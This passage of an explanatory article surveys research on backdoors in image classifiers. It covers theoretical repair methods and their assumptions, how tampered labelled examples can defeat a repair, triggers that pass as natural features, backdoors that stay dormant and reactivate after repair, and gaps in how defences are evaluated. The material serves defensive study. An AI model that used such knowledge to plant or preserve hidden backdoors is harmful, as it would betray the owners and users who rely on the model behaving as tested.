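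2. For each product on the list, multiply its value by the correct label on many fresh labelled examples, and take the average. This estimates the true coefficient.
3. Build a new model from the listed products and the estimated coefficients.

The backdoor has almost no effect on the list. The theorem requires the suspect model to be accurate enough that each of its coefficients is within τ/3 of the true one. In the example, a coefficient whose true value is ½ is at least ⅓ in the suspect model, and one whose true value is zero is at most ⅙, so the defender can tell them apart. The rest of the new model comes from the labelled examples.

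### The step that contaminated examples break

The second step fails if an attacker can tamper with the labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues assume this does not happen. Each example contributes a number between −1 and 1 to the average, so replacing 1% of the examples can shift a coefficient by up to 0.02.

An attacker who wants the wrong answer for one tax return can also add copies of that return with the wrong label, which shifts all the coefficients in the harmful direction at once. The new model then depends on the attacker's choices, which the proof was meant to rule out.

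A defender without labels might use the suspect model's answers in the second step. The averages would then estimate the suspect model's coefficients, which the attacker can adjust within the τ/3 limit. The new model would still leave out every product not on the list, so it might lose much of the backdoor, but the theorem would not guarantee this.

Unlabelled data has no value in this setting. The theorem assumes that every combination of features is equally likely, so the defender can generate any number of inputs at random, and only the correct labels are scarce.

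The accuracy requirement is also strict. For yes-or-no labels, the theorem requires the suspect model's error rate to be at most (τ/12)², which is about 0.17% even for the two-feature tax rule. Pang and colleagues' backdoored traffic-sign models were wrong on 1% to 4% of clean images.

### Straight lines and curves

The other two kinds of rule have numerical answers that are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the input. For these, the defender computes a safe answer to one input x* at a time. In the basic versions, the defender needs labelled examples only to check the model's accuracy.

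For a linear rule, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through x*, at distances r and r′ from it, and asks the suspect model for its answers there, f(x) and f(x′). Extending the line back to x* gives the estimate:

(1 − λ) f(x) + λ f(x′), where λ = r ÷ (r − r′)

If the answers are 11 at distance 4 and 13 at distance 5, then λ is −4 and the estimate is 5 × 11 − 4 × 13 = 3. The defender repeats this with many pairs of points and takes the median estimate. The attacker may have chosen x* to contain a trigger, but the suspect model receives only random points, never x* itself, and it is accurate on nearly all random points.

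Extending a line magnifies errors. If the first answer were 11.1, the estimate would be 3.5 instead of 3. In high dimensions, random points tend to lie at similar distances from x*, which magnifies errors further. To guarantee an error of at most δ with n input values, the theorem requires the suspect model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the model's error would have to be about 61,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the repaired answer. For a polynomial of degree d, the defender uses d + 1 points, and the required accuracy rises much faster.

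An improved linear method magnifies errors less. It compares the suspect model's answers with the labels on fresh examples, estimates any constant bias the attacker built in, and subtracts it. This step again requires clean examples, since an attacker who could falsify them could distort the correction.

None of these theorems cover traffic-sign photographs, which are not spread evenly over all possible images and have no known simple formula for their correct labels. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the correct labels follow no pattern, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting the same number of new labelled examples.

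### Limits on any defence

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies the theoretical setting closest to distillation. The defender can inspect the suspect model but gets only examples which that model has labelled, and the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. If the defender has unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the task. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible when the models are complex enough for obfuscation to hide their workings.

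*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result about attackers who act only through the labels of poisoned training data. If a training procedure can plant a backdoor from 500 examples, it can also learn from 500 examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with 500 examples from the same source, each correctly marked as a trigger or not, could run the procedure and reconstruct the attacker's rule, even if the attacker used a secret key.

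However, someone with a contaminated unlabelled set does not know which images contain the trigger. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting or removing a backdoor.

### Triggers and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that, without further assumptions, a defender cannot identify triggers by inspecting the images, however cleverly, because a trigger is just another feature of the data.

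In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these photographs became more likely to classify other things with hats as cats. A photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible and correctly labelled, and nothing in it shows whether an attacker added the hat or the cat was really wearing one.

A model trained on unpoisoned data can still have what most definitions would count as a backdoor. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and Khaddaj and colleagues cite an earlier finding that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models.

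Every defence therefore assumes something about the data or the attack, and an attacker can try to violate the assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues group the existing ones as follows:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's features | The attacker designs the poison to blend in |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | The trigger is large but looks natural, like a hat |
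| Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Useful features appear in more examples than the attacker can alter | Some useful features are rare |

They attribute the last assumption to Levine and Feizi's certificates and consider it unrealistic for real datasets.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when exactly k training examples have it. The strength of the feature is:

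s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful trigger should have high strength, since a few poisoned examples change the model's answers a lot. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the trigger is clearly the strongest feature, and a linear formula predicts the effect of each training example well enough, the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Solving it exactly is impractical, so they used an approximate search. To estimate the formula, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each attack.

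They then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained new models. Across eight attacks, accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%.

The assumption failed at first in one of these attacks. Random halves of the training set contained so many poisoned images that adding a few more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The score for separating poisoned from clean images, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance, was 60.9. It rose to 99.3 when the researchers used smaller random subsets. They noticed the failure because they knew which images were poisoned, which a defender would not know.

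### What a low attack success rate can miss

A repair could remove the trigger that the experimenters know about and leave another in place. It could also only weaken the known trigger. Yan and colleagues found that a weakened trigger can work again when an image contains several copies of it.

The backdoor may also still be in the weights. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) summarise two NeurIPS 2024 papers on this problem in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*. Min and colleagues found that models with a low ASR after repair can quickly recover their backdoors. Zhu and colleagues found that existing repairs can leave a dormant backdoor that can be reactivated later. A low ASR just after repair is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor will stay inactive if the owner keeps training the model.

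Overall accuracy can also be misleading. Song and colleagues compared accuracy on each class before and after repair. In the table, D3 is a repair method that pushes the weights away from their backdoored starting point.

| Images and trigger | Repair | ASR after repair (%) | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Largest loss in one class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, patch | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 5.73 | −1.91 | 52.00 |
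| CIFAR-100, pattern that varies by image | D3 | 0.05 | +0.72 | 25.00 |
| Traffic signs, patch | I-BAU | 0.01 | −1.01 | 29.44 |
| Traffic signs, pattern that varies by image | I-BAU | 0.85 | +0.69 | 25.19 |

A large loss of accuracy in one class has little effect on the average over many classes, and gains in other classes can cancel it out. Pang and colleagues' distillation lowered accuracy on the traffic signs by 0.86 points. If all 43 classes were equally common, a 37-point loss in one class alone would lower the average by as much.

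Defenders need labelled test images from every class to find the damage a repair causes, because checking only the class they suspect can miss it. In 36 of the 48 combinations that Song and colleagues report, the attacker's target class was never the one damaged most. Different repair methods also tended to damage different classes.

### How researchers test defences

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences. Only about 58% of the defences were tested against an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. More than 73% of the evaluations used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used the full ImageNet collection.

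Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, using each defence's default settings. The results depended heavily on the dataset. Meta-Sift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, where it kept accuracy at roughly 66% to 80% and ASR at most 1%. On CIFAR-100, its average accuracy was only 9% to 13%. The researchers acknowledge that tuning the settings might have improved such results.

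Some defences also damaged models that had no backdoor. On CIFAR-100, the average accuracy of these models was 39.6% after I-BAU and 68.3% after Neural Attention Distillation. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied a lot for more than half of them. The attack success rate from a single run can therefore be far from the average.

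Neither evaluation measures what happens when the repair data is contaminated. Abad and colleagues vary the poisoned share of the original training set from 0% to 20%, but assume throughout that the defender has a trusted set of clean examples. Song and colleagues give every repair method in their main benchmark a trusted clean subset that is 5% of the size of the training set.

For each repaired model, Song and colleagues also report the most accurate version with an attack success rate of at most 10%. A defender could not select that version without the attacker's trigger and a labelled test set.
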